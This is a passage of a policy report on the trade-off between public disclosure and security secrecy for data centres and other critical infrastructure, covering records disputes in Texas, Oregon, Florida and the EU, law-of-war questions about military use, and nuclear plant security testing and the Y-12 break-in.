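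ERCOT wants to publish data centres' water use, electricity demand and noise levels. Only six of more than 400 projects had agreed by 3 December, according to *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (Foxhall, 2026). The commission, which oversees ERCOT, is in court to keep locations secret. The two positions are compatible only if a published project can't be matched to a place, but noise levels are of little use to neighbours who don't know which project is next door.

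### A calculation with invented numbers

Officials often settle disputes over publishing facts about a site by saying that sharing information that could help terrorists is dangerous. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) call this answer incomplete. Almost any useful fact could help someone, so officials need to estimate how much it would help and compare that with what the public would lose if the fact were withheld.

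The extra harm that an official should expect each year from publishing a fact is:

extra harm = chance of an attack × proportional rise in that chance × loss from an attack

All the numbers in the following table are invented to show how the calculation works. They are not estimates of the real danger to any site.

| Site and fact | Chance of attack per year | Rise caused by publication | Loss from an attack | Extra expected harm per year |
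|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary site, county | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | $500 million | $500 |
| Ordinary site, its one vital power connection | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $500 million | $25,000 |
| Frontier site, county | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $10 billion | $100,000 |

Suppose publishing either a site's county or its vital connection would save the public $20,000 a year per site through better planning. The official should then publish the ordinary site's county but not its vital connection. Hiding the county would be worthwhile only if publishing it raised the chance of an attack by more than 40%.

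More is at stake at the frontier site, so with the same $20,000 benefit from publishing, even a 0.2% rise in the chance of an attack would justify secrecy. But a famous frontier site is already on public maps, so publishing its county again might not raise that chance at all. The benefit of publishing is also larger, because the site uses far more water and power. The case for withholding the county is stronger for a secret frontier site, at least until someone finds it in satellite images.

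The proportional rise is the hardest figure to estimate, and most arguments about secrecy are about its size. If an attacker has several possible targets and publication leads them to choose one data centre over another, the chosen site's owner suffers but the public may be no worse off. Owners therefore have a reason to want more secrecy than is good for the public. Disclosure can also lower the chance of an attack if it shows that a site has strong defences.

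### Whether a site does military work

An attacker may care more about whether a data centre does military work than about any answer in the Texas survey, because military work can change whether a strike is lawful. Military work there also matters to people who live next door or rent servers in the building, since they may share the danger.

The main rule, in a 1977 treaty called Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, is that attackers may aim only at military objectives. An object such as a building qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States and Iran have signed the treaty but not ratified it, though the United States accepts the basic definition as law.

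A data centre that processes targeting information for an army could meet both conditions, even if most of its customers are civilians. One that stores an army's old payroll records probably would not. Training a frontier model is harder to classify. The model might be useful to soldiers a year later, but it is difficult to call such a remote and uncertain advantage definite. Some American lawyers argue that an enemy's war-sustaining industries can also be targets, but many other states and scholars reject this wider view.

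A strike on a site that meets the definition can still be unlawful. The attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For a cloud data centre, that calculation should arguably include harm to the hospitals and emergency services that rely on it, though lawyers disagree about how to count lost data and interrupted services. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building has a military use, the treaty requires the attacker to presume that it does not.

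Under these rules, honest disclosure might help protect a site, because a credible statement that it does no military work could make a strike harder to justify. An independent record of tenants might have helped settle whether the Ukrainian data centres that Russia named did military work. But a government at war is unlikely to publish such a record, and an attacker who ignores the law would use it as a list of targets.

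A public list of civilian-only sites would cause a related problem. If 90 of 100 operators stated publicly that they did no military work, suspicion would fall on the ten that said nothing. To protect those ten, a government might have to stop the other 90 from making the statement.

Much of this information is already public at the company level. In December 2022 the Pentagon announced that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle would compete for cloud work worth up to $9 billion. That kind of knowledge was enough for Iran's Revolutionary Guard to accuse Amazon of supporting the US military. The announcement doesn't identify the buildings where the work is done, and these can change quickly because cloud companies move jobs between sites. A published label linking a building to military work could soon be wrong, which would be dangerous if an attacker relied on it.

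Telling only those at risk is a compromise, but it is awkward in practice. Local emergency planners could learn of a military tenant in confidence and prepare for a fire or a strike. Other tenants have an equally good reason to know, but one of them might be a company subject to a rival state's intelligence laws.

The treaty requires governments to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible, and to avoid placing them in densely populated areas. A government could therefore put its most sensitive military computing in separate buildings, away from homes and civilian servers. The buildings would be easier to identify as military, but fewer civilians would be near them in an attack. Where separation isn't practical, a council could ask whether a data centre's contracts allow military use before approving it. Residents would then know what risk they were accepting, but not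 whether an army was using the building on any given day.

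## What secrecy has been used for and what it costs in public trust

When the Texas utility commission went to court over data-centre locations, it said it feared a terrorist attack. Critics of secrecy say that officials and companies also use confidentiality rules to hide facts that have little to do with security, and that hiding them turns neighbours into opponents. There is good evidence for the first claim, although the rules used are seldom security laws. The second is harder to prove, because residents who object to secrecy usually also object to water use, noise or electricity bills.

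### Five disputes and their legal grounds

| Case | Facts at issue | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 2026 | Water use of 36 data centres | Customer privacy | The utility refused to release recent figures |
| The Dalles, Oregon, 2021–22 | Google's annual water use | Trade secrets | The city released ten years of totals |
| Texas after the West explosion, 2014 | Inventories of dangerous chemicals | Homeland security | The attorney general backed the refusal |
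| Florida, 2026 | Plans for new data centres | Competition | A new exemption failed, and so did a ban on NDAs |
| European Union, since 2024 | Energy and water figures for each site | Commercial interests | The figures are still secret, and journalists have filed a complaint |

Officials cited security only to withhold the chemical inventories, which came from chemical plants. The five cases show which laws officials use to withhold such facts. Reporters or lawyers took up these cases because someone objected, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

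### San Antonio's water meters

A television station asked the San Antonio Water System for three years of water records for 36 data centres in Bexar County. The utility refused to release anything recorded since it introduced smart meters, around 2023. According to KSAT's *Texas law shields San Antonio-area data center water usage from public records*, the utility relied on a state law that protects information from such meters. Diego Bernal, the state representative who wrote the law, said it was meant to keep families' water records away from payday lenders and that the utility was "absolutely not" reading it as intended.

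The utility has a reasonable defence. In February 2026 the Texas attorney general's office ruled, in a case from the city of Corpus Christi, that the law also covers commercial customers. A utility that ignored the ruling would be taking a legal risk. Bernal thinks utilities already have the power to solve the problem, but an amendment would be safer.

A data centre's water use became confidential because the utility changed the meter, although the figure was no more sensitive than before. There is good reason to protect frequent readings from a house, which can show when a family is at home, but a data centre's yearly total reveals nothing about anyone's private life. An amendment could therefore exclude large business customers from this protection, or protect detailed readings and release annual totals.

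These records matter beyond San Antonio because data centres could account for 3% to 9% of Texas's water use by 2040, according to an estimate by University of Texas at Austin researchers reported by KSAT. The law does not stop the companies from publishing their own figures.

### Google's water use in The Dalles

In the Oregon case, the City of The Dalles sued Mike Rogoway, a reporter at *The Oregonian*, and the newspaper's publisher, according to the Wasco County Circuit Court's *Stipulated General Judgment of Dismissal* (2022). The AI Now Institute's *Amend State Transparency Laws to Ensure Public Disclosure* mistakenly says that Google sued a newspaper, and a local reporter, Peterson, mistakenly wrote in *City of TD Votes to Settle suit with The Oregonian* that the newspaper sued the city. These mistakes are understandable because Google had agreed to pay the city's legal bills and the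 publisher also asked the court for orders against the city.

In September 2021, Rogoway asked the city of The Dalles how much water it had supplied to Google's data centres in 2020. The city said the figure was a trade secret. The county's district attorney disagreed and ordered the city to release it, but the city went to court instead. The mayor said Google was worried about competitors learning how it cooled its servers, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon’s city of The Dalles*. The committee's lawyer represented the newspaper.

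Google's worry was plausible. A rival that knew the site's water and electricity use could calculate how much water it used per unit of energy, then guess the cooling method. But Google changed its mind before any court had ruled, and the city settled in December 2022. The city agreed to release yearly water-use totals for 2012 to 2021, to do the same for later years on request, and to pay $53,173 in legal fees.

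The figures showed that Google's water use had nearly tripled in five years and that its data centres took more than a quarter of the city's water. Google then said it would no longer treat water use at any of its US data centres as a trade secret. It probably would not have done so if the annual totals had been valuable to competitors.

After the settlement, the city can still claim trade secrecy for more detailed records, such as individual meter readings. No judge decided whether a data centre's water use can be a trade secret, so another town could fight the same case from the beginning. To prevent this, the AI Now Institute wants states to declare that information about energy use, water use and tax relief in a developer's application is never a trade secret. It also wants developers to hand over digital copies of their documents, because some might otherwise show them to officials only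 in person or on a video call, leaving no record for a resident to request.

### Chemical inventories after the West explosion

An explosion at a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, killed 15 people in April 2013. US law requires businesses to report the dangerous chemicals they store, and for decades Texas had shown these reports to anyone who asked. On 22 May 2014, the office of Greg Abbott, then the state's attorney general, ruled that the health department should withhold them. When an ammonium nitrate store in Athens, Texas, caught fire soon afterwards, the department refused to give reporters the store's inventory, according to WFAA's *Hazardous chemical lists no longer public record in Texas* (2014).

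The refusal had a real security argument behind it. Ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, was the main ingredient of the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. The Texas Homeland Security Act protects information that shows the specific location of chemicals likely to end up in such a weapon. Abbott called the ruling a "win-win", because residents could still write to any company and get an answer within ten days. "You know where they are if you drive around," he told reporters, according to The Texas Tribune (2014).

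That procedure gives some protection, since an attacker who writes to companies leaves a record and can't search the whole state at once. But it works badly for residents, who would have to guess which businesses to ask and may have no right to ask some of them. The Texas Attorney General's *OR2015-17235* (2015), a later ruling on the same kind of report, notes that the chapter of the law on non-manufacturing businesses gives no right to ask them directly. Those businesses could include a dealer that stores and sells fertiliser without making it.

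The 2015 ruling also shows how secrecy can expand. The Texas Attorney General would usually have withheld only the details that revealed where the chemicals were. But this requester had asked for the reports on one named site and already knew its location, so the office reasoned that hiding those details would achieve nothing and withheld the reports entirely.

The office recognised the public's legitimate interest in the reports, but found that the law's "unconditional mandate of confidentiality" did not allow it to consider that interest. Officials in Texas therefore could not follow RAND's advice to compare the benefit of hiding a fact with the harm. A security exemption for data centres could have the same defect if legislators write it without a public-interest test.

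### Florida's paired bills

FlaglerLive reported that a Florida Senate committee approved two bills by Senator Bryan Avila on the same day in January 2026. One would have banned NDAs that stop officials from telling the public about a possible data centre. The other would have let a company ask a city or county to keep its plans confidential for up to a year.

The bills could have worked together, although they seem contradictory. The terms of an NDA depend on what a company can get a town to sign. The second bill would have set the same time limit for every company, allowed confidentiality only before a formal application, and required officials to disclose that the project was a data centre. Residents would have known that a data centre was planned, but not which company was behind it.

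A broader part of the bill would have protected "confidential business information" for as long as the company treated it as private. This included security measures, which are sensible to protect, but also business plans and anything that might help a competitor. Florida's constitution requires legislators to explain why the public needs any new exemption. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), their explanation, which did not mention attacks, was that disclosure could harm a company in the marketplace and drive data centres away from the state.

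The Florida Senate's *House Message Summary* (2026) records that the Florida House removed the ban on NDAs and the requirement to disclose that a project is a data centre. The exemption bill died on 13 March. Florida Phoenix cites a report that the House rewrote the main bill after conversations with the White House, which favours AI development. Governor Ron DeSantis had wanted stricter transparency rules but signed the bill.

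Florida still ended up with slightly less secrecy than before. An older law lets economic development agencies keep any company's plans confidential for 12 months and extend that by another 12. The enrolled act rules out the extension for data centres. It also requires applicants seeking at least 100,000 gallons of water a day for a large data centre to list their sources and amounts in the permit application. Officials can't approve a large data centre's water permit without a hearing.

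### The EU's confidential database

The EU collects the kind of information about data centres that American residents ask for, but withholds most of it from the public. Under a regulation adopted in March 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy use, water use and waste heat to a European database. The Commission sees all the data, each national government sees the figures for its own country, and the public sees only national and EU totals.

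In its first draft, the European Commission already planned to publish totals instead of individual figures. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also wanted to block access to the individual figures through freedom of information requests. They proposed identical wording, which the Commission added almost word for word, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

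Microsoft gave commercial and security reasons, which Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation* quotes at length. It said that electricity and data traffic figures would show competitors where demand was growing. It also said that hackers would learn from a site's total bandwidth how much traffic they needed to overwhelm it, and that frequent traffic figures would let them see whether an attack was working. Attackers could also use electricity figures to find important sites, it said.

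The bandwidth argument is persuasive. The electricity argument is weaker for large sites, because outsiders can already estimate their power from satellite images. Neither argument applies to water. A regulation based on security could have protected the traffic figures and released the rest, but the Commission relied on commercial confidentiality and withheld every figure for every site.

Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting if the figures became public. Even with the promise of secrecy, only about 770 data centres, or 36% of those that should report, had done so, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable. If the errors are evenly spread, it has reliable figures for fewer than three in ten of the data centres that should report.

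The confidentiality rule may also be unlawful. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information, lets governments protect commercial secrets but requires them to weigh the public interest. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that officials must do this in each case. The committee that oversees the treaty also found against Slovakia, whose nuclear regulator had declared whole categories of information secret. If a blanket rule breaks the treaty at nuclear plants, where the security case for secrecy is much stronger, a blanket rule for data centres' water use will be hard to defend.

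Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the rule could breach the EU's obligations, and in May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop it. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports requested the figures from all 27 member states and then took the matter to the Aarhus committee, as they explain in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026).

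On 21 September 2026, the Commission published a rating scheme that would put a sustainability label on individual data centres. The first labels should appear in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The law firm Philip Lee notes that the information on the label will be public, while the other figures stay confidential. Lighthouse Reports objects that the labels show efficiency ratios instead of the amounts a site uses. A town short of water needs to know how much water a site uses.

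### Secrecy that was justified

Some refusals to release information are better justified. In 2020, for example, Texas withheld utilities' emergency plans, which would have told customers little about their bills or water supply.

The Texas Legislature's 2025 bill, *An Act relating to the application of the open meetings law*, shows how legislators can define such an exemption. It protects measures "solely intended" to defend critical infrastructure against computer intrusion, and lets officials discuss them in private. It covers network diagrams and encryption details only if their release would make a break-in easier. An agency that wants to withhold a diagram must therefore connect it to that harm, and could not use the clause to withhold a water bill. Nobody in either chamber voted against the bill.

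Even this bill covers more than network defences, because it includes the limits on public bodies' cyber insurance. The reason is plausible, since a criminal who knows how much an insurer will pay can demand exactly that much. But taxpayers have a reason to know whether their city has enough cover, and the clause requires no proof of harm.

The EU has a similarly limited exemption. According to Philip Lee, the draft rating rules exempt data centres that serve only defence or civil protection from reporting to the database. Sites that do both military and civilian work would still have to report. This addresses Microsoft's concern about secret government sites without hiding the water use of ordinary ones.

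These examples suggest that legislators can protect real security details without much difficulty. In the disputed data centre cases, officials mostly used rules on privacy and commerce to withhold information. A state that narrowed only its security exemption would therefore leave most of the secrecy in place.

### Whether secrecy creates opponents

Opposition to data centres is widespread. Public Citizen, which campaigns against NDAs and has an interest in a high figure, says that seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities. Local decisions also show opposition. San Marcos, Texas, voted to ban data centres in the summer of 2026. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline published alongside Data Center Dynamics' *European Commission proposes energy and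 water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers*.

Local opposition blocked $18 billion worth of US data center projects between May 2024 and March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion worth, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Residents in those disputes complained mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and property values.

Those numbers don't show what part secrecy played. Secrecy came up in a dispute in Cibolo, a city near San Antonio, where a company called Legacy Investing plans a 243,000-square-foot data centre. A council member said she learned of its approval from a news article. Davin Hicks, a resident who started a petition against it, told KSAT, "People are outraged because nobody knows and they just pop up." He also called data centres' water consumption "ridiculous", and KSAT describes the lack of transparency as one more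 reason for his opposition.

Hicks couldn't check that belief against local figures because the utility won't release them. Even if the planned building would use little water, its developer can't point to the records of similar sites nearby to prove it. This kind of secrecy hurts companies with good records as well as residents, since people will tend to assume the worst.

Developers' own decisions are stronger evidence. Microsoft had commercial reasons to keep using NDAs with local governments, but gave them up while opposition was blocking its projects. It evidently thought that secrecy was making matters worse, or at least that openness would harm it less than the delays.

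Other evidence suggests that openness alone would not satisfy many opponents. West Feliciana Parish put its contracts online, but residents still worry about noise, water and tax relief. When The Dalles released Google's figures, people learned that the company's water use had nearly tripled, which was unlikely to reassure them. Loudoun County's residents have lived beside data centres for years, so surprise can't be the main reason they object.

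Local officials in Tucson, Arizona, had signed NDAs over a data center campus called Project Blue, and residents learned from reporters that Amazon was the likely user. Residents also objected to how much water and electricity the campus would use in a desert. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against the project. The developer later proposed a cooling system that would use much less water, but many opponents were not persuaded. By then they had little reason to trust the developer's figures, and they still objected to the electricity demand.

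Some opposition to data centres is opposition to AI itself. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes the largest data centres as focal points for public resistance to AI companies. Publishing a water plan won't win the support of someone who fears losing a job to AI or thinks the technology is dangerous.

Florida's legislature dropped the ban on NDAs from its final bill but kept the rule that large data centres must pay the full cost of their electricity service. This hints that politicians take complaints about electricity costs more seriously than complaints about secrecy. Lobbying may explain the choice better than public opinion does, but the members who voted for the bill evidently thought they could defend it to voters without the transparency rules.

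To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare similar projects, some announced early and others late. That would be hard in Virginia, where about four in five of the localities studied had signed NDAs. The comparison would also need to allow for timing. In Menomonie, Wisconsin, opposition stopped a data centre within months of residents learning about it. Secrecy may have made them angrier, or may only have postponed an argument they would have had anyway.

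On this evidence, secrecy seems to add to opposition more often than it creates it. Residents start out worried about water, bills or noise, then learn that officials had the answers and had promised not to share them. After that, residents find even accurate information from those officials less convincing.

### The shooting in Indianapolis

In 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a data centre. Bloomberg Government presented the attack as a sign of growing tension over AI construction, but did not identify a suspect or say whether secrecy had anything to do with it. The case shows that supporting a data centre can be dangerous for a local official, but it is not evidence that NDAs lead to violence.

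Secrecy could still affect who faces threats. When a company negotiates through a shell company, the council member who votes for the project may be the only person involved whose name residents know. Naming the company earlier would let angry residents complain to it instead of to the council member.

Companies are buying more protection. A senior executive at Salute, which provides services to most of the world's data-centre operators, reported "an incredible uptick" in questions about security in the weeks before the end of April. Some sites have robot guard dogs and biometric checkpoints. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data-centre professionals, more than half of respondents named human threats, from inside or outside the company, as the biggest risk to their sites. Local opposition can't explain all of this concern, since Iran had bombed Amazon's data centres weeks earlier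 and the survey also counted threats from insiders.

Violence also gives companies and officials a better argument for secrecy. After a shooting, a council has good reason to withhold its members' home addresses, and perhaps the names of junior staff who work on a permit. Hiding the project's water use or its owner's name would be much harder to justify, because that would not protect an official at home.

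### Protest, photography and drones

Critical-infrastructure status usually helps operators get government advice and support. It can also expose people near a site to heavier penalties, depending on national or state law.

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gives them more government help during an attack or outage. This designation is separate from the Public Order Act 2023, which makes it a crime to interfere with "key national infrastructure", with up to 12 months in prison. The Act's original list covered roads, railways, airports, oil, gas, power stations and newspaper printing, but not data centres. Police have used the Act against members of Just Stop Oil, a climate group, who marched slowly along London roads. Ministers could add data centres to the list, which would apply the same penalties to protests that disrupt them.

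Several US states increased the penalties for trespassing on critical infrastructure after protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016. Under Oklahoma's law, passed in 2017, an organisation that conspires with trespassers can be fined ten times as much as an individual. A group that helped to organise a protest could therefore face a ruinous fine if some of the protesters crossed a fence.

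In 2018, Louisiana made trespassing near pipelines a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. Within weeks, deputies were arresting opponents of the Bayou Bridge pipeline, and they also arrested a journalist covering the protests. The local prosecutor dropped the charges in 2021. By then the protesters had spent almost three years under threat of prison, which is enough to discourage others.

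These prosecutions concerned pipelines, so they show only how such laws could affect data-centre protests. Whether the laws would apply depends largely on how they define critical infrastructure. The Texas cybersecurity bill lists "communication infrastructure" and "cybersecurity" systems, along with power plants and substations, but does not name data centres. An operator could argue that its servers fall under one of the first two categories. Bloomberg Government reports that some operators are building their own substations, which the bill would cover even if it did not cover the server halls.

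People in the United States can generally photograph whatever they can see from a public road, including critical infrastructure, but drone use is more restricted. Texas makes it a crime to fly a drone below 400 feet over listed facilities, which include substations, power plants and large livestock farms. The same law also restricts using drones to photograph private property for surveillance, with exceptions for estate agents and academic researchers, among others, but not for journalists.

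Two press associations and a reporter challenged the law, and a federal judge struck down the main restrictions in 2022. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2023, so the restrictions are in force again. A Texas reporter who wants to show how many generators stand beside a data centre may therefore have to buy a satellite image, while a foreign intelligence service can use its own satellites.

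## Can oversight behind closed doors hold operators to account?

Controlled disclosure is new to AI companies, but other industries have used it for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear plants, has staged mock attacks on them since 1991. In 2004 it stopped publishing each plant's security results. Operators of weapons sites, chemical plants and other critical infrastructure have also shared secrets with overseers, and the results have been mixed.

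### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

A nuclear plant can't operate until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved its security plan. The plan must show how the guards would defeat a hypothetical attack called the design basis threat. The NRC sets the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, but keeps these details secret.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC made this threat tougher in 2003. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) says that NRC analysts first proposed a list of weapons based on intelligence about terrorists. The industry objected that some would be too expensive to defend against, and the analysts dropped some weapons although the intelligence had not changed. The commissioners then removed two more that the analysts thought terrorists might plausibly use. NRC officials said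 the analysts' changes came from further study, not industry pressure. GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what a private guard force can reasonably do, but criticised them for doing so without explicit criteria.

Plants also don't have to defend against an "enemy of the United States", such as a foreign government. The NRC wrote that exemption in 1967 with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind.

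Inspectors test a nuclear plant by walking round the site and planning an attack on its weak points, with advice from special-operations soldiers. Mock attackers with laser weapons then try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the pool of spent fuel. One team of guards fights them while another protects the real plant. If the inspectors find a serious problem, they stay until the operator has fixed it or put a temporary measure in place.

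In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of these exercises during 18 inspections, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. It rated the guards effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Bad weather and a government shutdown prevented three more exercises. From 2018 to 2025, the NRC rated the guards ineffective in eight exercises, with no more than two in any year.

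These secret tests can lead companies to spend heavily on security. GAO watched one inspection in which mock attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, though problems with the laser equipment left the outcome in doubt. The company spent another $37 million on security over the next six months and then passed a second inspection. GAO did not name the plant, so the company was probably responding to the regulator rather than to public anger.

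### Notice, extra guards and friendly attackers

The tests were once much easier to prepare for. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviewed 80 evaluations from 1991 to 2001, when plants received up to a year's notice. Many owners used the time to train their guards, build barriers or bring in more people. An NRC official told GAO that plants used more guards than their security plans required in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, on average 80% more.

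| Defences used in the test | Evaluations | Guards lost at least one exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced beforehand | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| Only those in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

Owners chose whether to reinforce, so the extra preparation may not explain the whole difference. But an owner could send the extra guards home after the test, and the NRC could not object because those guards weren't in the plan. The results were therefore weak evidence of how well the plant was protected on an ordinary night.

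Across both groups, guards lost at least one exercise in 36% of evaluations. In 2025 at most two of the 18 inspections, or 11%, included an ineffective exercise. Plants appear to have improved even though the NRC was no longer publishing their individual results. The most likely reasons are the tougher rules, higher spending and more frequent tests that followed the September 2001 attacks. Outsiders have to trust that the NRC's exercises today are at least as hard as the earlier ones, although GAO's auditors, who could see the secret details, found that the exercises had become more realistic by 2006.

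By then the NRC gave only 8 to 12 weeks' notice. Guards could still learn too much about the mock attack, and during one safety check GAO saw an employee make gestures that might have revealed the attackers' targets. A full mock battle can hardly be a complete surprise, because the plant needs a second team of guards and everyone must know that the weapons are fake. But inspectors can arrive unannounced to see whether guards are awake and alarms work.

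The mock attackers also need a reason to try hard. In the 1990s many were off-duty guards or managers, some of whom might have preferred to lose. In 2004 the NRC let the industry's lobby group hire the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers. Public Citizen pointed out that Wackenhut also guarded nearly half the country's nuclear plants. The NRC replied that the attackers would not judge the results and that it would deal promptly with any who did not perform rigorously.

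### What the NRC stopped publishing

Before September 2001, anyone could look up most of what NRC security inspectors had found at a nuclear plant and compare it with other plants, according to the NRC's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information* (2008). But publishing the ratings did not make them accurate. At one plant an inspector found a guard who had been asleep for more than half an hour, yet the NRC reported on its website that the plant was meeting its security objectives. GAO found that the NRC had put 72 security violations in 2000 and 2001 in its mildest category, for which owners did not have to reply in writing, and none in a more serious category.

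The NRC took all its security findings off the public record in August 2004. Its chairman, Nils Diaz, said it had spent months weighing openness against the risk of misuse by "those who wish us harm" (NRC, 2004). The commission had also broadened its 2002 test for secrecy, which covered information that would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit", to include anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful".

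Congress now receives an annual report whose confidential part describes each finding and whose public part mostly gives totals. In *Public Comment* (2008), the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, asked what someone living near the Indian Point plant in New York could learn from a report that didn't name the plants.

The NRC's website now shows whether a plant has a security finding above the lowest grade, though it doesn't describe the problem. But all eight ineffective exercises since 2018 received the lowest grade, "very low security significance". A plant whose guards failed a mock attack can therefore look the same online as one with a minor fault.

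Secrecy also spread from security to safety. In 2004 the NRC began withholding all inspection results, including those about safety, for certain plants that make nuclear fuel. In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at one of them, in Erwin, Tennessee, and could have started a dangerous chain reaction. The public did not learn of it for more than a year. In 2007 the commissioners told their staff to release many of the withheld safety documents with the sensitive details removed.

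### Owners take over the tests

The nuclear industry has tried to take control of the tests before. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a long-standing critic of the NRC, recounts the history in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). By 1998, guards at 27 of the 57 plants tested had failed to stop the mock attackers. Plant owners lobbied against the programme and the NRC cancelled it. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, objected internally without success. The NRC restored the programme only after staff leaked their concerns to the press.

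Plant owners then proposed to run the exercises themselves while the NRC watched, a plan Orrik called "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". The attacks of September 2001 ended that plan, and in 2005 Congress required the NRC to test each plant at least every three years.

The NRC has now adopted a similar plan. In February 2026, its *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed letting owners write the attack scenarios, subject to the NRC's approval, and having inspectors stop rating exercises "effective" or "ineffective". The commissioners agreed in April and went further. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commission will run its own exercises until the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. After that, it will only observe one exercise the owner conducts.

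Jeremy Groom, who leads the NRC's reactor office, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Groom said owners know their plants better than inspectors do, so their help will make the scenarios more realistic. He added that dropping the ratings should encourage both sides to learn from an exercise instead of trying to win it.

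NRC staff had listed several risks of their own proposal. People might doubt the commission's independence if owners helped design their own tests, and might think owners less accountable if poor results no longer counted as violations. The staff also wanted two exercises per inspection, because a single one can end quickly or test only one route into the plant, but the commissioners kept the number at one. Guards with a 10% chance of losing each exercise would pass one 90% of the time and two in a row 81% of the time, so even two exercises give only modest reassurance.

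Lyman calls the handover legally dubious. Under the 2005 law, the commission "shall conduct" the evaluations and limit conflicts of interest, and it is hard to see how watching an owner's exercise does either. The public will also lose information, because without ratings the NRC will be unable to count failures. Its staff acknowledge in their paper that the annual report to Congress will have to change.

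The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would also loosen other requirements. Lyman says that under the rule, a meltdown caused by attackers would not count as radiological sabotage if the public's radiation dose stayed within set limits.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee holds the country's largest stock of weapons-grade uranium. The Department of Energy owns the complex and pays contractors to run and guard it. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences, reached the wall of the uranium store and splashed blood on it. The site's security budget that year was about $150 million.

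The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that almost every layer of defence had failed. A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Another camera showed the activists who had broken in, but the guard operating it did not notice them. Guards who heard hammering on the wall thought it was maintenance workers. The first guard to arrive saw the activists only when they walked up to the patrol car to surrender.

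Overseers had known about some of these problems. In *Security Lapses at Nuclear Complex Identified 2 Years Before Break-In*, Priest (2012) revealed that classified reports from 2010 had described broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards. Contractors and federal officials also received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody worked out what the faults meant together. The site's official ratings stayed high because they relied on the contractors' self-assessments.

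Federal officials at Y-12 told the Inspector General that they could no longer make the contractor carry out repairs. A new management system let contractors supervise much of their own work, and the officials believed they had no right to step in as long as the contractor had identified a fault and put a temporary substitute in place. The substitute was usually a guard sent to check each alarm. One official said repairs might never happen, which would make the substitutes permanent.

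After the break-in, the site reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours and began repairing them. Five senior contractor officials moved to other jobs or retired, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *How an 82-year-old exposed security lapses at nuclear facilities*. The Energy Department released its own 110-page review only after a records request, and with heavy redactions, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*. The review, too, blamed federal officials for giving the contractors too much freedom.

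During the follow-up inspection, an inspector found a copy of a test in a patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported. The questions and answers had reached many employees. Investigators found no evidence that the guards' employer had meant to cheat, but they doubted the testimony of the contractors who denied it, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

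Publishing the positions of Y-12's broken cameras in 2010 would have been reckless. Publishing a count of overdue repairs, without locations, would have given intruders little help and might have embarrassed the department into acting. But reports alone might not have been enough. At a 2013 hearing in the U.S. Congress, one legislator complained that reviews of the department's nuclear security had identified the same problem for more than a decade.

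### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

Congress let members of the public see sensitive facts about chemical plants in limited amounts, rather than sending inspectors to look on their behalf. A 1990 law required plants holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals to estimate their worst possible accident, including how far a toxic cloud might spread and how many people lived within reach. About 15,000 plants filed reports in 1999. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had planned to put them online, but the FBI warned that terrorists could search them for the deadliest targets.

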